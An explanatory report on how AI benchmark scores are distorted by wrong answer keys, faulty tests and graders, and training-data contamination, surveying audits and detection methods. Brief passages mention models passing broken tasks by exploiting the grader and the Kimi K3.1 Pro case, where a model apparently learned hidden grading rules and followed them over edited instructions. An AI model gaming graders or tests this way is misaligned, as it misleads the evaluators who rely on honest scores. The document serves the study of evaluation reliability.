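The simplest fault is a wrong stored answer. One physics question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions from CAIS and the company Scale AI, describes four stars and asks for the ratio $(1-\cos\theta_{14})/(1-\cos\theta_{34})$, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between stars $i$ and $j$. The answer key had $-\sqrt{2}$, which is impossible because a cosine is never more than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol correctly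 answered $2-\sqrt{2}$. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that whoever wrote the stored answer did the algebra correctly but made a mistake in the final arithmetic.

Other questions have no single right answer because their writers left something out. One problem in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, is to find the lowest energy of a system of quantum spins. It doesn't specify whether the formula uses Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Physicists use both, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. A worse case, from the benchmark PRISM-Physics, is a question about how long an electron took to reach a detector. It lists three possible times but gives no distance or speed. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the information was insufficient, but the answer key had 33 nanoseconds.

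Tests in software benchmarks can fail a patch that works. One item in SWE-bench Verified comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task is to make pylint's diagrams show the types that programmers have declared. The developer's fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the task description. A patch that does the same job with a differently named function makes the tests crash before they check any behaviour. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls such tests "narrow". This item remained in the Verified version even though three engineers had reviewed each problem to filter out such items.

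Tests that OpenAI calls "wide" check for things the prompt left out. In an item from the algebra library SymPy, the developer had fixed three issues with one function together. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so a model that follows the description exactly will fail.

Tests can also accept incomplete work. If the SymPy item had listed all three issues but tested only one, a patch that fixed only that one would have passed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* calls such tests "low-coverage tests". They raise scores, while the other faults mostly lower them.

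Finally, the grader can misread a response even when the question and the stored answer are both sound. A problem in the benchmark PHYBench asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight $P$. GPT-5.6-Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, and the stored answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by $\sqrt{6}$ gives the second, but the grader, which measures how far apart two expressions are in form, gave the answer no credit. Grader faults are the easiest to repair because the models don't have to answer again, as they do after a change to the question. When Epoch AI found a grader fault in FrontierMath in January 2026, it could regrade the answers that models had already submitted.

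### How many items are faulty

FrontierMath was checked unusually carefully before its release. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20. But in May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid.

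Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath on 12 June after a human review. The change log in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose and rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest.

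The gap between 5% and 42% probably reflects how hard the problems are to check. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and a reviewer who reads the solution without redoing the work can easily miss an error. Rechecking takes much less effort with models that can attempt the problems themselves.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did a similar review of HLE in *HLE-Verified*, checking all 2,500 questions, including those that models get right. Outside experts first judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several models then attempted each question eight times, to show where they disagreed with the key, and in-house experts made the decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections to the flawed questions that looked repairable, and the in-house experts settled the final wording, which produced 1,143 revised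 questions. The experts could not establish whether the remaining 689 were valid.

Fewer than 73% of HLE's questions may have given wrong scores, because some of the revised questions had a fault only in the worked solution, which the standard grading doesn't use. But many stored answers were wrong. One gave the wrong part of the brain as the site of the damage behind a complete paralysis of the nerve that moves the eye. The corrections raised seven models' scores by 7.8 to 11.5 points on the text-only questions, and by 30 to 40 points on the subset where the reviewers had changed the question or the answer.

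The best-known figure for SWE-bench Verified, that 59.4% of tasks have serious faults, covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs of the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked every issue they raised. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that were too narrow and 18.8% had tests that were too wide. The remaining faulty tasks had other problems.

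The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a model had struggled with. It represents 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. The true rate is higher if any of the 362 tasks outside the audit is faulty. o3 passed those tasks consistently, so their graders can't be rejecting all correct work, but some could be accepting incomplete work.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks, and then audited it too. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts. In one review of these tasks, AI agents with access to the code ran tests and investigated the failures several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review labelled 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a second review, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken,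 or 34.1%. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not select, so both counts leave out any faulty tasks it missed. OpenAI attributes the faults to the source of the tasks, since developers write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the prompt doesn't include, and don't design them to judge other people's solutions.

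The most lopsided results come from physics. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues examined text-only questions from six benchmarks. From three that draw on existing exercises and exams (PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics), they collected the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt. Physics PhD students attributed 148 of these 152 failures to the benchmark or its grader and four to the model. With HLE's physics questions included, they attributed 238 of 250 failures to the benchmark or its grader.

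The rule-based graders of PHYBench and PRISM-Physics caused 88 of the 130 failures on those two benchmarks. On HLE, the grader caused only four failures, while the question or stored answer caused 86.

### Finding errors from the pattern of answers

Reviews like these take teams of specialists. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found suspicious items by comparing 114 models' answers to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four require choosing the best of several responses, and the other three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics, including a version of GSM8K.

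The idea is that stronger models should agree with a correct answer key more often than weaker ones. If agreement falls as the models get stronger, the key is probably wrong. Land and Bikel describe each item with a curve from item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for human exams:

$$P=c+(d-c)\,\sigma(a(\theta-b)).$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ matches the answer key, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The item's difficulty $b$ sets the ability level around which the curve rises, and $a$ sets how steep it is. A very weak model matches the key with probability $c$, and a very strong one with probability $d$.

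Land and Bikel first estimated every model's ability using only the 16,300 items that ranked the models in roughly the usual order, so that bad items would not distort the scale. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted the curve to each item twice. The first fit sets $d=1$, so the strongest models always match the key. The second sets $d=0$, so they never do, and the formula reduces to $c(1-\sigma)$, which falls as ability rises. The method flags the item if the falling curve fits the answers better.

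An item fits the rising curve if only the best models get it right, however hard it is. It fits the falling curve if weak models match the answer key half the time and the best models almost never do. An item's overall failure rate doesn't show which curve it fits.

The method flagged 874 items. Land and Bikel could not have people review 20,000 items, so they had GPT-5.4 weigh the judgements of several strong models on each stored answer. Excluding items it considered a matter of opinion, GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. It judged 81% of all flagged items to be either mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. The method flagged fewer than 1% of the GSM8K items but 32% in the hardest chat section of RM-Bench, a test for models that judge responses. In one item from another benchmark, the response labelled as better wrongly states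 that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

The 95% is partly circular, since it measures how well one strong model agrees with other strong models when they disagree with the answer key. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed which items looked most suspicious, but this doesn't rule out a mistake that the strong models share. When weak models guess and strong ones choose the same tempting wrong answer, the pattern looks the same as when the key is wrong. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as a list for people to review.

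A cruder method, which ranks items by how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key, does nearly as well. Of its top 200 items, 91.5% were real errors. Either method needs a good range of models. When Land and Bikel's method used only seven, the share of real errors among its 100 highest-ranked items dropped from 98% to 71%.

### Ceilings and rankings

Suppose a benchmark rejects every right answer on a share $e$ of its items, and a model would get a share $p$ of the items right under a perfect key. If the faults are equally common among easy and hard items, the model scores $p(1-e)$. Even a perfect model can't score more than $1-e$.

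If $e=10\%$, a weak model with $p=20\%$ scores 18%, and only about 2% of its failures come from errors in the test. A strong model with $p=95\%$ scores 85.5%, and about two-thirds of its failures do. The test also understates differences between strong models. A model with $p=99\%$ makes a tenth as many errors as one with $p=90\%$, but they score 89.1% and 81%, so the better model appears to make more than half as many.

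Faults like these can make a limit of the test look like a limit of the models. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) reported that models had solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57%, at least once. It estimated that endless reruns of all those models would solve less than 70%. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that the remaining 20% were out of reach for the models of the time. The later audit found errors in 42%. If every one of those errors had kept a correct answer from getting credit, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%. Some of them probably didn't, but a good part of the models' apparent limit must have come from the answer key.

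When a model's score exceeds the share of sound items in a benchmark, the excess must come from faulty items. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. That minimum is about 8 points with the pipeline's count of broken tasks and about 14 with the engineers' count. A model might pass a broken task because the tests accept an incomplete fix, because it guessed an unstated requirement, because it saw the published solution in training, or because it exploited the grader.

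The same calculation gives a worse result for SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI measured Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026, which is 485 of the 500 tasks. Only 418 tasks are free of the faults that OpenAI reported, so the model passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had called "extremely difficult or impossible" to solve. The engineers may have been too pessimistic about some of these tasks. Still, when the top two models are three tasks apart, their order could depend on which one happens to choose a function name that a test requires, such as `get_annotation`.

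Faults that affect all models equally narrow the gaps between their scores but don't change their order. This is roughly what happened on FrontierMath, and on HLE as a whole, where the seven models finished in the same order after the corrections. On the HLE questions that Zhai and colleagues revised, the order changed, and GPT-5.2 went from third, with 14.4%, to first, with 52.5%. The other questions diluted this effect in the total score.

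A fault is most likely to change the ranking of models when it penalises one model's habits. Under PHYBench's original grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%, Claude Fable 5 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol 26.5%, averaged over four attempts. After the audit, they scored 89.9%, 87.6% and 90.2% respectively. Most of the original 20-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol had little to do with physics, presumably because GPT-5.6-Sol wrote its formulas in forms that the grader handled badly.

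Wrong keys also distort measures of *calibration*, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its rate of success. A model that is sure of a right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. On the revised HLE questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 with the corrected key.

### Whether the corrected scores are too high

Most of these audits started from the models' failures, and AI helped with many of them. Both choices could make the corrected scores too high.

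Let $r$ be the share of items on which the grader rejected correct work, and $w$ the share on which it accepted wrong work. The true score is the observed score plus $r$ minus $w$. An audit of failures estimates $r$ but not $w$, so its corrections can only raise the score. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, low-coverage tests, which can accept wrong work, were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the AI pipeline. Not every model will benefit from every such task, but an error of several points is quite possible.

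Auditing only the questions that one model failed also favours that model. On four of the six physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues removed faulty questions only if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed them. Faulty questions stayed in if Fable 5 or Gemini had lost a point on them but GPT-5.6-Sol had not. GPT-5.6-Sol came first on all six corrected benchmarks, but its rise from last to first on PHYBench, where it led by 0.3 points, deserves little weight.

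The effect of the removals is clearest on HLE's physics questions. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% on the original 202 questions, or about 96 right answers, and 78.7% on the 116 that remained, or about 91. The number of right answers did not increase, so the whole rise in the score came from dropping 86 questions that the model had failed. The higher score is fair if all 86 were faulty, and Ansari and colleagues point out that in many cases the model's answer was correct and the stored answer was wrong. But if the reviewers were wrong to remove 17 of the 86, the score should be about 69%.

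Reviewing only the questions a model failed can't fully explain why scores rise after corrections, however. Specialists reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, including those the model had answered correctly. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. With the same grader, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Zhai and colleagues also reviewed the whole of HLE and found that its faults had lowered every model's score.

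The effect of using AI in the review is harder to assess. The PhD students who reviewed the 250 failures saw an AI-written preliminary review of each one, which could have nudged them towards excusing the model. Two students reviewed 196 of the failures and chose the same label for 140, or 71%. In 34 of the 56 disagreements, they differed only over whether to blame the question or the grader. In the other 22, one student blamed the model and the other didn't. A third reviewer settled each case. If all 22 had been decided against the model, it would have been at fault in no more than 34 of the 250 failures, instead of 12, and the test would still have been at fault in at least 86%. This calculation doesn't cover failures where the AI review misled both students in the same way.

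CritPt's official answers are secret, so the reviewers worked out their own, with one reviewer per problem and AI tools allowed. Before any questions were repaired, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against these answers on 56 problems, compared with its published score of 32.3% on all 70. Either the official grading rejects many correct answers, or the reviewers' answers are biased towards what models tend to answer. Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and its Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% with those corrections, which makes the first explanation more likely.

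AI reviewers labelled 200 SWE-bench Pro tasks broken, fewer than the 249 identified by engineers, who formed their own view before seeing the AI's analysis. This is some evidence that AI auditors don't automatically excuse AI models, although both groups worked from a list produced by an automated filter.

A better audit would sample passes and failures at random and hide the model's response until the reviewers had settled on an answer. The protocol for CritPt and CMT-Benchmark partly met this standard, because reviewers were asked to outline their own approach before they read any stored solution.

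## Test questions and answers in the training data

Errors in an answer key mostly lower scores, but *contamination* can raise them. Contamination occurs when a model gets information about the answers other than by using the ability under test. This can happen in several ways during training. Developers train language models on trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, where benchmark makers usually publish their questions and answers.

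### Four routes

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts leaks by what entered the training data and which precaution would have kept it out.

*Direct* contamination means that the training data contain the test item itself, whether word for word, translated, reformatted or partly reworded. Keeping the items secret prevents this.

In *derivative* contamination, the training data contain the material someone used to write a test item. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private benchmark in clinical genomics whose makers drew on published case reports. The benchmark never leaked, but a model trained on the reports can recall the answers from them. Keeping the benchmark secret doesn't prevent this, so the makers have to track where each item came from or write items that require combining several sources.

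*Temporal* contamination occurs when the training data include the outcome that a test item asks the model to predict. Suppose an item gives the evidence available in a past year and asks which gene causes a disease. If researchers have since found the gene and the training data include the discovery, the model can recall the answer instead of predicting it. A search for copied text can miss this because the item itself may be new. Evaluators can avoid the problem by using only questions whose answers were still unknown when the training data ended.

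In *distributional* contamination, the items are new but follow a pattern that is very common in the training data. Models that do well on newly written word problems often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to decide on such changes before scoring and to report the scores on both versions, with margins of error. (They also have a category for answers that a model obtains during the test, which has nothing to do with training.)

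The distinction between direct and derivative leaks matters for SWE-bench because developers had merged its bug fixes into public projects before the benchmark existed. Training on Django's current source code therefore exposes a model to many of the answers, even if the training data excludes SWE-bench itself, so keeping the benchmark secret would not have prevented the leak.

The distributional category is the hardest to apply, since learning common patterns is also a large part of what people mean by competence. *DatalogBench* (2026) tests whether models can write programs in Datalog, a database query language, and takes all its tasks from public sources. Many of the tasks need standard constructions, such as finding everything reachable from a starting point in any number of steps. *DatalogBench* treats knowing these as ordinary competence and argues that a benchmark that penalised it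 would measure the wrong thing. This is compatible with Angulo and colleagues' view that earlier exposure is contamination only if it lets a model reach the score without the ability claimed. Whether a familiar pattern counts as contamination therefore depends on the claim the score is meant to support.

Angulo and colleagues also had two outside coders read 41 model releases and evaluation papers and record what each disclosed about these matters. The coders often disagreed. Their agreement beyond chance on 29 of the documents, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 depending on the question, with a median of 0.21. One coder who repeated the work agreed with their own earlier codes at 0.84, so a single person can apply the scheme consistently. The two coders differed mostly over when a question applied to a document, and less over what the document stated. Kappa also falls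 when nearly every document gets the same code, which accounts for some of the low values. The four routes are still useful for checking what a precaution leaves open, but the audit's counts of who discloses what are rough.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. A program splits each item into overlapping runs of several words, searches the training data for them, and flags the item if it finds enough matches. This method requires access to the training data, which few developers share with outsiders. It also misses reworded or translated items. In a 2023 experiment that Angulo and colleagues cite, Yang and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters on rephrased test items. Such filters failed to detect the items, and the model performed as well as GPT-4, which was then far ahead of models that size.

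In July 2026, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) disclosed that the training data for Soofi S, an open German-English model funded by the German government, had included paraphrased questions from GPQA. This happened because the GPQA questions are in a part of the dataset called "train", the usual name for material that anyone may train on, even though GPQA is only a test.

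The model's GPQA score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, which raised no alarm because a healthy training run produces the same kind of curve. The final score was also believable. Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with the same architecture but different training data, scored 33.8% on the 198-question version, and a better mix of data could plausibly have added ten points. The report's discussion of results attributes the model's gains in reasoning and science mainly to a late training phase rich in reasoning data. The headline averages now leave out GPQA and a group of held-out benchmarks that the developers withdrew.

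Benchmark makers can also check their new tasks against existing public ones. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of new software tasks, describes a comparison of every task with 499,647 records from 93 public collections. The comparison matched project identifiers and measured how similar the prompts and code were in meaning, so rewording would not necessarily have hidden a match. A language model then reviewed the closest pairs. It found no duplicates, though a minority of the tasks change the same component as a public task in a different way. This shows that the tasks are new compared with other benchmarks, but it can't show what was in any model's training data.

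### Reading the model's probabilities

Without the training data, an auditor can look for traces in the model. A language model gives every token a probability based on the text before it, and the average log-probability of a text $x_1,\dots,x_T$ is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Text that appeared often in a model's training data tends to score high. The auditor compares the average score of the benchmark's items with that of similar text that can't have been in the training data, and treats an unusually high average as a sign that the model was trained on the items.

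*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) notes that a model can predict a test set well without having memorised it. Some text, such as "How many apples does she have left?", is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it. The method also needs token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. A survey by Fu and colleagues, cited by Opoku and Banahene in *CleanScore* (2026), found that detectors of this kind can do no better than guessing on the huge datasets used in pretraining.

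Oren and colleagues (2024) avoided having to estimate how predictable a text should be by testing the order of the items instead. The order in most benchmark files is arbitrary, but a developer who trains on the file also trains on that order. The auditor computes the probability the model assigns to the items in their published order and in $m$ random orders. If the model never saw the file, the published order is equivalent to another random order, so the chance that it receives a higher probability than all $m$ others is $1/(m+1)$, or 1% with 99 random orders.

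This test has a provable false-alarm rate and doesn't need a second model known to be clean. Opoku and Banahene recommend it over their own method for anyone who wants positive evidence of a leak. It requires token probabilities and a benchmark whose items are in arbitrary order. If the makers sorted the items by topic, any model might assign a higher probability to the published order. The test also misses leaks that don't preserve the order, for instance if the developer shuffled the items before training or the items appeared separately on different web pages. A positive result doesn't show how many points the leak added to the model's score.

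### Asking the model to finish the text

Another approach hides part of an item and asks the model to supply it, which works even through an ordinary chat service. *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that verify chip designs, hid two passages in the specifications of each of 60 tasks and asked four models to restore them, which gave 480 answers. The models rarely restored the exact wording, and *DVBench* takes this as support for a low risk of contamination. This is reasonable evidence that the models had not memorised the wording, but a model that remembered the substance of a specification and not its phrasing would get the same result.

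False alarms are also possible, because a model can sometimes infer the rest of a text from the part it sees, especially in code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a probe with a control group that partly addresses this. Each model saw the first 40% of a block of changed lines from a reference solution and had to continue it, and a near-verbatim continuation counted as recall. For the control group, the model did the same with other changes to the same projects, some made before its training data ended and some after.

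Three Claude models had memorised some of the projects, but none recalled the benchmark's code more often than other code written before that model's training data ended. A test of the benchmark's code alone might have led someone to conclude that it had leaked. The comparison doesn't rule out a leak, though, because nearly all the benchmark's tasks are older than the models, which may have seen both kinds of code in training. No model that had memorised ten or more projects did measurably better on tasks from those projects.

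#### Three developers' models and SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 rested on contamination as well as the faulty tests described in the previous section. OpenAI began to suspect contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible. In one task, from Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't mention. The model drew on the release notes and reasoned that such a parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2, and it was in fact added in 4.1.

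OpenAI then had GPT-5 automatically question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests. It had 15 turns to vary its approach and could write the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model graded how much task-specific information the other model revealed beyond what GPT-5 had supplied. When the judge rated the contamination as strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

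Each of the three models could reproduce the reference fix, or details of the task description word for word, for at least some tasks. The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest that a model saw the task in training. Given only the identifier of a Django task, Gemini produced the details of the description, the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the task. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix exactly, but its prompt included the information that the function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, which is most of the solution. Claude quoted four lines and a comment that a fix had removed from the astronomy library Astropy, but the prompt described what those lines did, so a model that had read only the old code might have been able to quote them. Every model is given the old code anyway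 when it takes the test.

The interrogation shows that all three developers' models had been exposed to benchmark tasks, but not how much this affected the leaderboard, because OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could reproduce or how much higher the models scored on them. On SWE-bench Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

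### New questions and reworded questions

If a model has learned the answers to particular questions, it should do worse on equally hard ones that it has never seen. In 2024 Zhang, Da and colleagues tested this by writing GSM1k, a new set of school arithmetic problems designed to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems for some model families and hardly at all for others. This method requires no access to a model's internals or training data, but the auditor has to write many new problems and make sure they are as hard as the old ones. A model's accuracy may drop because it memorised GSM8K items, or because it trained on so many similar problems that it depends on their typical phrasing and number sizes.

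CleanScore, Opoku and Banahene's method, isolates the effect of wording by comparing a model's scores on benchmark questions and reworded versions. Each sampled question has two rewrites with the same numbers, facts and answer. A question's gap is the model's score on the original minus its average score on the rewrites, so a model that solves the original and only one rewrite has a gap of 0.5. The average gap across questions measures how much the public wording raises the model's score.

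The rewriting can itself change the difficulty. In a study that Opoku and Banahene cite, models without the contamination scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, than on the originals. CleanScore therefore includes a private set of questions that no model can have seen, with rewrites made under the same rules. The gap on these control questions estimates what rewriting does by itself. Since the effect might be somewhat different for the benchmark's questions, the auditor also allows for a mismatch of up to $\rho$ points. If the benchmark gap lies between $L$ and $U$ and the control gap between $L_C$ and $U_C$, the advantage due to exposure lies between

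$$L-U_C-\rho\quad\text{and}\quad U-L_C+\rho.$$

For example, suppose the benchmark gap is between 2 and 10 points, the control gap is between −1 and 5, and $\rho$ is 1. The effect of exposure could then be anywhere from −4 to 12 points. The raw gap suggests a leak, but the corrected range includes zero, so it doesn't show whether there was one.

Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a school science test. No model showed an advantage that suggested it had seen the questions in training, but the audit could easily have missed one. The upper limit on the advantage was about five points or less in four of the ten model-benchmark pairs. In the other six it was higher, up to 21 points. When Opoku and Banahene planted a ten-point advantage, their rule for declaring a leak caught it in only 5 to 11% of audits.

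They also measured how much of a leak a paraphrase audit can detect. They deliberately trained four models on the exact wording of a hundred of the audited questions, with four training runs for each model. Accuracy on those questions rose by 25 points compared with questions kept out of the training. Accuracy on paraphrases that the models had never seen rose by 19 points. A paraphrase audit measures only the difference between these gains, which is 6 points. They estimated that such an audit would miss 76% of the effect, with a margin from 50% to more than 100%. On ARC, the rewrites left the answer options unchanged, so a model that had memorised the correct option could still pick it out.

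A good result in a paraphrase audit is evidence that a model hasn't memorised the wording of the questions, but only weak evidence that it hasn't memorised the answers. Rewording an old benchmark to guard against memorisation has the same weakness. Opoku and Banahene cite Sun and colleagues, who compared twenty ways of updating a benchmark and found that no method that preserved the meaning gave a significant improvement on all the benchmarks.

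### Base models that recite the test

The clearest evidence of direct contamination comes from a November 2026 study of base models. A *base model* has been through pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not the post-training that teaches it to follow instructions. Evaluators usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples and then a question. After answering, the model may make up another question in the same format, because it has learned to continue text. The evaluation harness normally cuts off this extra text.

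In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the harness let four public base models keep writing after they answered a problem. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, solved problem 66 of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, each with its full description and the benchmark's own solution. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from problem 67. The objection that a model can guess the rest of an item from the visible part doesn't apply here, because none of this text was in the prompt.

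The study covered 20 benchmarks and counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any accompanying options or passage, and the stored answer, all in one place. It ignored differences in capitalization and spacing, but didn't count paraphrases or programs that worked but differed from the stored answer. Under this rule, ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of the science test OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base reproduced 6.7%, and neither reproduced any of OpenBookQA.

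The rule can still give false positives when items resemble each other. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can often produce the other. The rule flagged 13 to 14% of WinoGrande as leaked for each of the four models, and the study warns against treating this as evidence of leakage.

To find out how much the scores depended on leaked items, the researchers marked every one of them wrong and left the number of items unchanged. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which took it from first place among the four models to last. MiMo fell from 80.01 to 75.03, Hy3 from 79.86 to 78.55 and DeepSeek from 77.95 to 76.48. (About a third of the small losses of Hy3 and DeepSeek come from the false matches on WinoGrande.)

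#### What the adjusted score means

Marking a leaked item wrong assumes that the model couldn't have solved it without the leak. The published percentages can be used to check this assumption. If a model earned an adjusted score of 17.2% on GSM8K, and 19.9% of the items had not leaked, then it solved 17.2/19.9, or about 86%, of those items. The last two columns below come from this calculation for ERNIE.

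| Benchmark | Items recited | Score on all items | Adjusted score | Score on recited items | Score on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | about 86% |
| GPQA | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |

The adjusted score is a lower bound, the result if every recited answer came purely from memory. On HumanEval, ERNIE's adjusted score is 3.7%, although it solved all six of the problems that it was not found to have recited. Six problems are too few to establish much, but on GSM8K ERNIE solved about 86% of roughly 260 such problems, so its adjusted score of 17% clearly understates its ability. If each benchmark counted only the problems that ERNIE didn't recite, its average would be about 84, still the highest of the four models. The same calculation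 barely changes the other models' averages.

That 84 is probably too high, since strict matching misses leaks. HumanEval+, for example, has the same 164 questions as HumanEval, with more tests and some different reference solutions. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the questions, but only 6.1% counted as leaked, because the solution it wrote was usually not the one stored in HumanEval+. Its adjusted score was 78.7% on HumanEval+ and 3.7% on HumanEval, though its exposure to the two was practically the same. Under the loosest rule in the study, which requires only the question to match, ERNIE's adjusted average drops to 60.93.

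The limits on output length probably also hid some leaks. On MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, each model could write only 256 tokens, which left little room for reciting. ERNIE recited 9.2% of the tasks and solved 92% of the rest, while the other three models solved 72 to 77% of the whole set. ERNIE may be better at such tasks, or it may have been trained on many more of them than it had space to write out. The study cautions that a leak rate of zero doesn't show that the training data were clean.

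### Hidden grading rules

In early November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared to know some of the hidden tests in Terminal-Bench 4.0. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that in 23.3% of attempts, the model stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests as though they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the newer model still followed the hidden rule.

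*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports a replication in which each model worked on 63 tasks and a judge model looked for hidden rules that appeared neither in the instructions nor in anything the tested model had read while working. The judge found them in nine tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and in one for Kimi K3. The researchers then asked each model directly for the instructions and wrote the start of its reasoning so that it would continue with a list. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks, and Kimi K3 in six.

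One of these tasks is to harmonise a melody in four parts in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't mention vocal ranges, but the hidden tests check one for each voice, and the model listed all four. A knowledgeable musician might guess similar ranges. The results for Kimi K3 give an idea of how often a similar model guesses such rules or the judge finds them by mistake, and that rate was much lower. The edited tasks are stronger evidence, because a model that had merely guessed a sensible rule should drop it when the instructions contradict it.

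Nobody has shown how the rules got into the model. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3 with a large further round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards its successes. This makes post-training the likely source. The test files may never have been in the training text. If the model practised on the benchmark's own tasks, or close copies, it could have learned from the rewards what the graders check.

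The effect on the model's score is also unknown. IT之家 gives it as 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. If the model had succeeded on all nine tasks in the replication only because it recalled a rule, the recall would have been worth about 14 points on those 63 tasks. It may have passed some of them anyway and failed others in spite of the rule. (Both Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also lost more than 13 points on altered versions of familiar coding tasks, but this can happen without any test item in the training data.)

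### How many points a leak is worth

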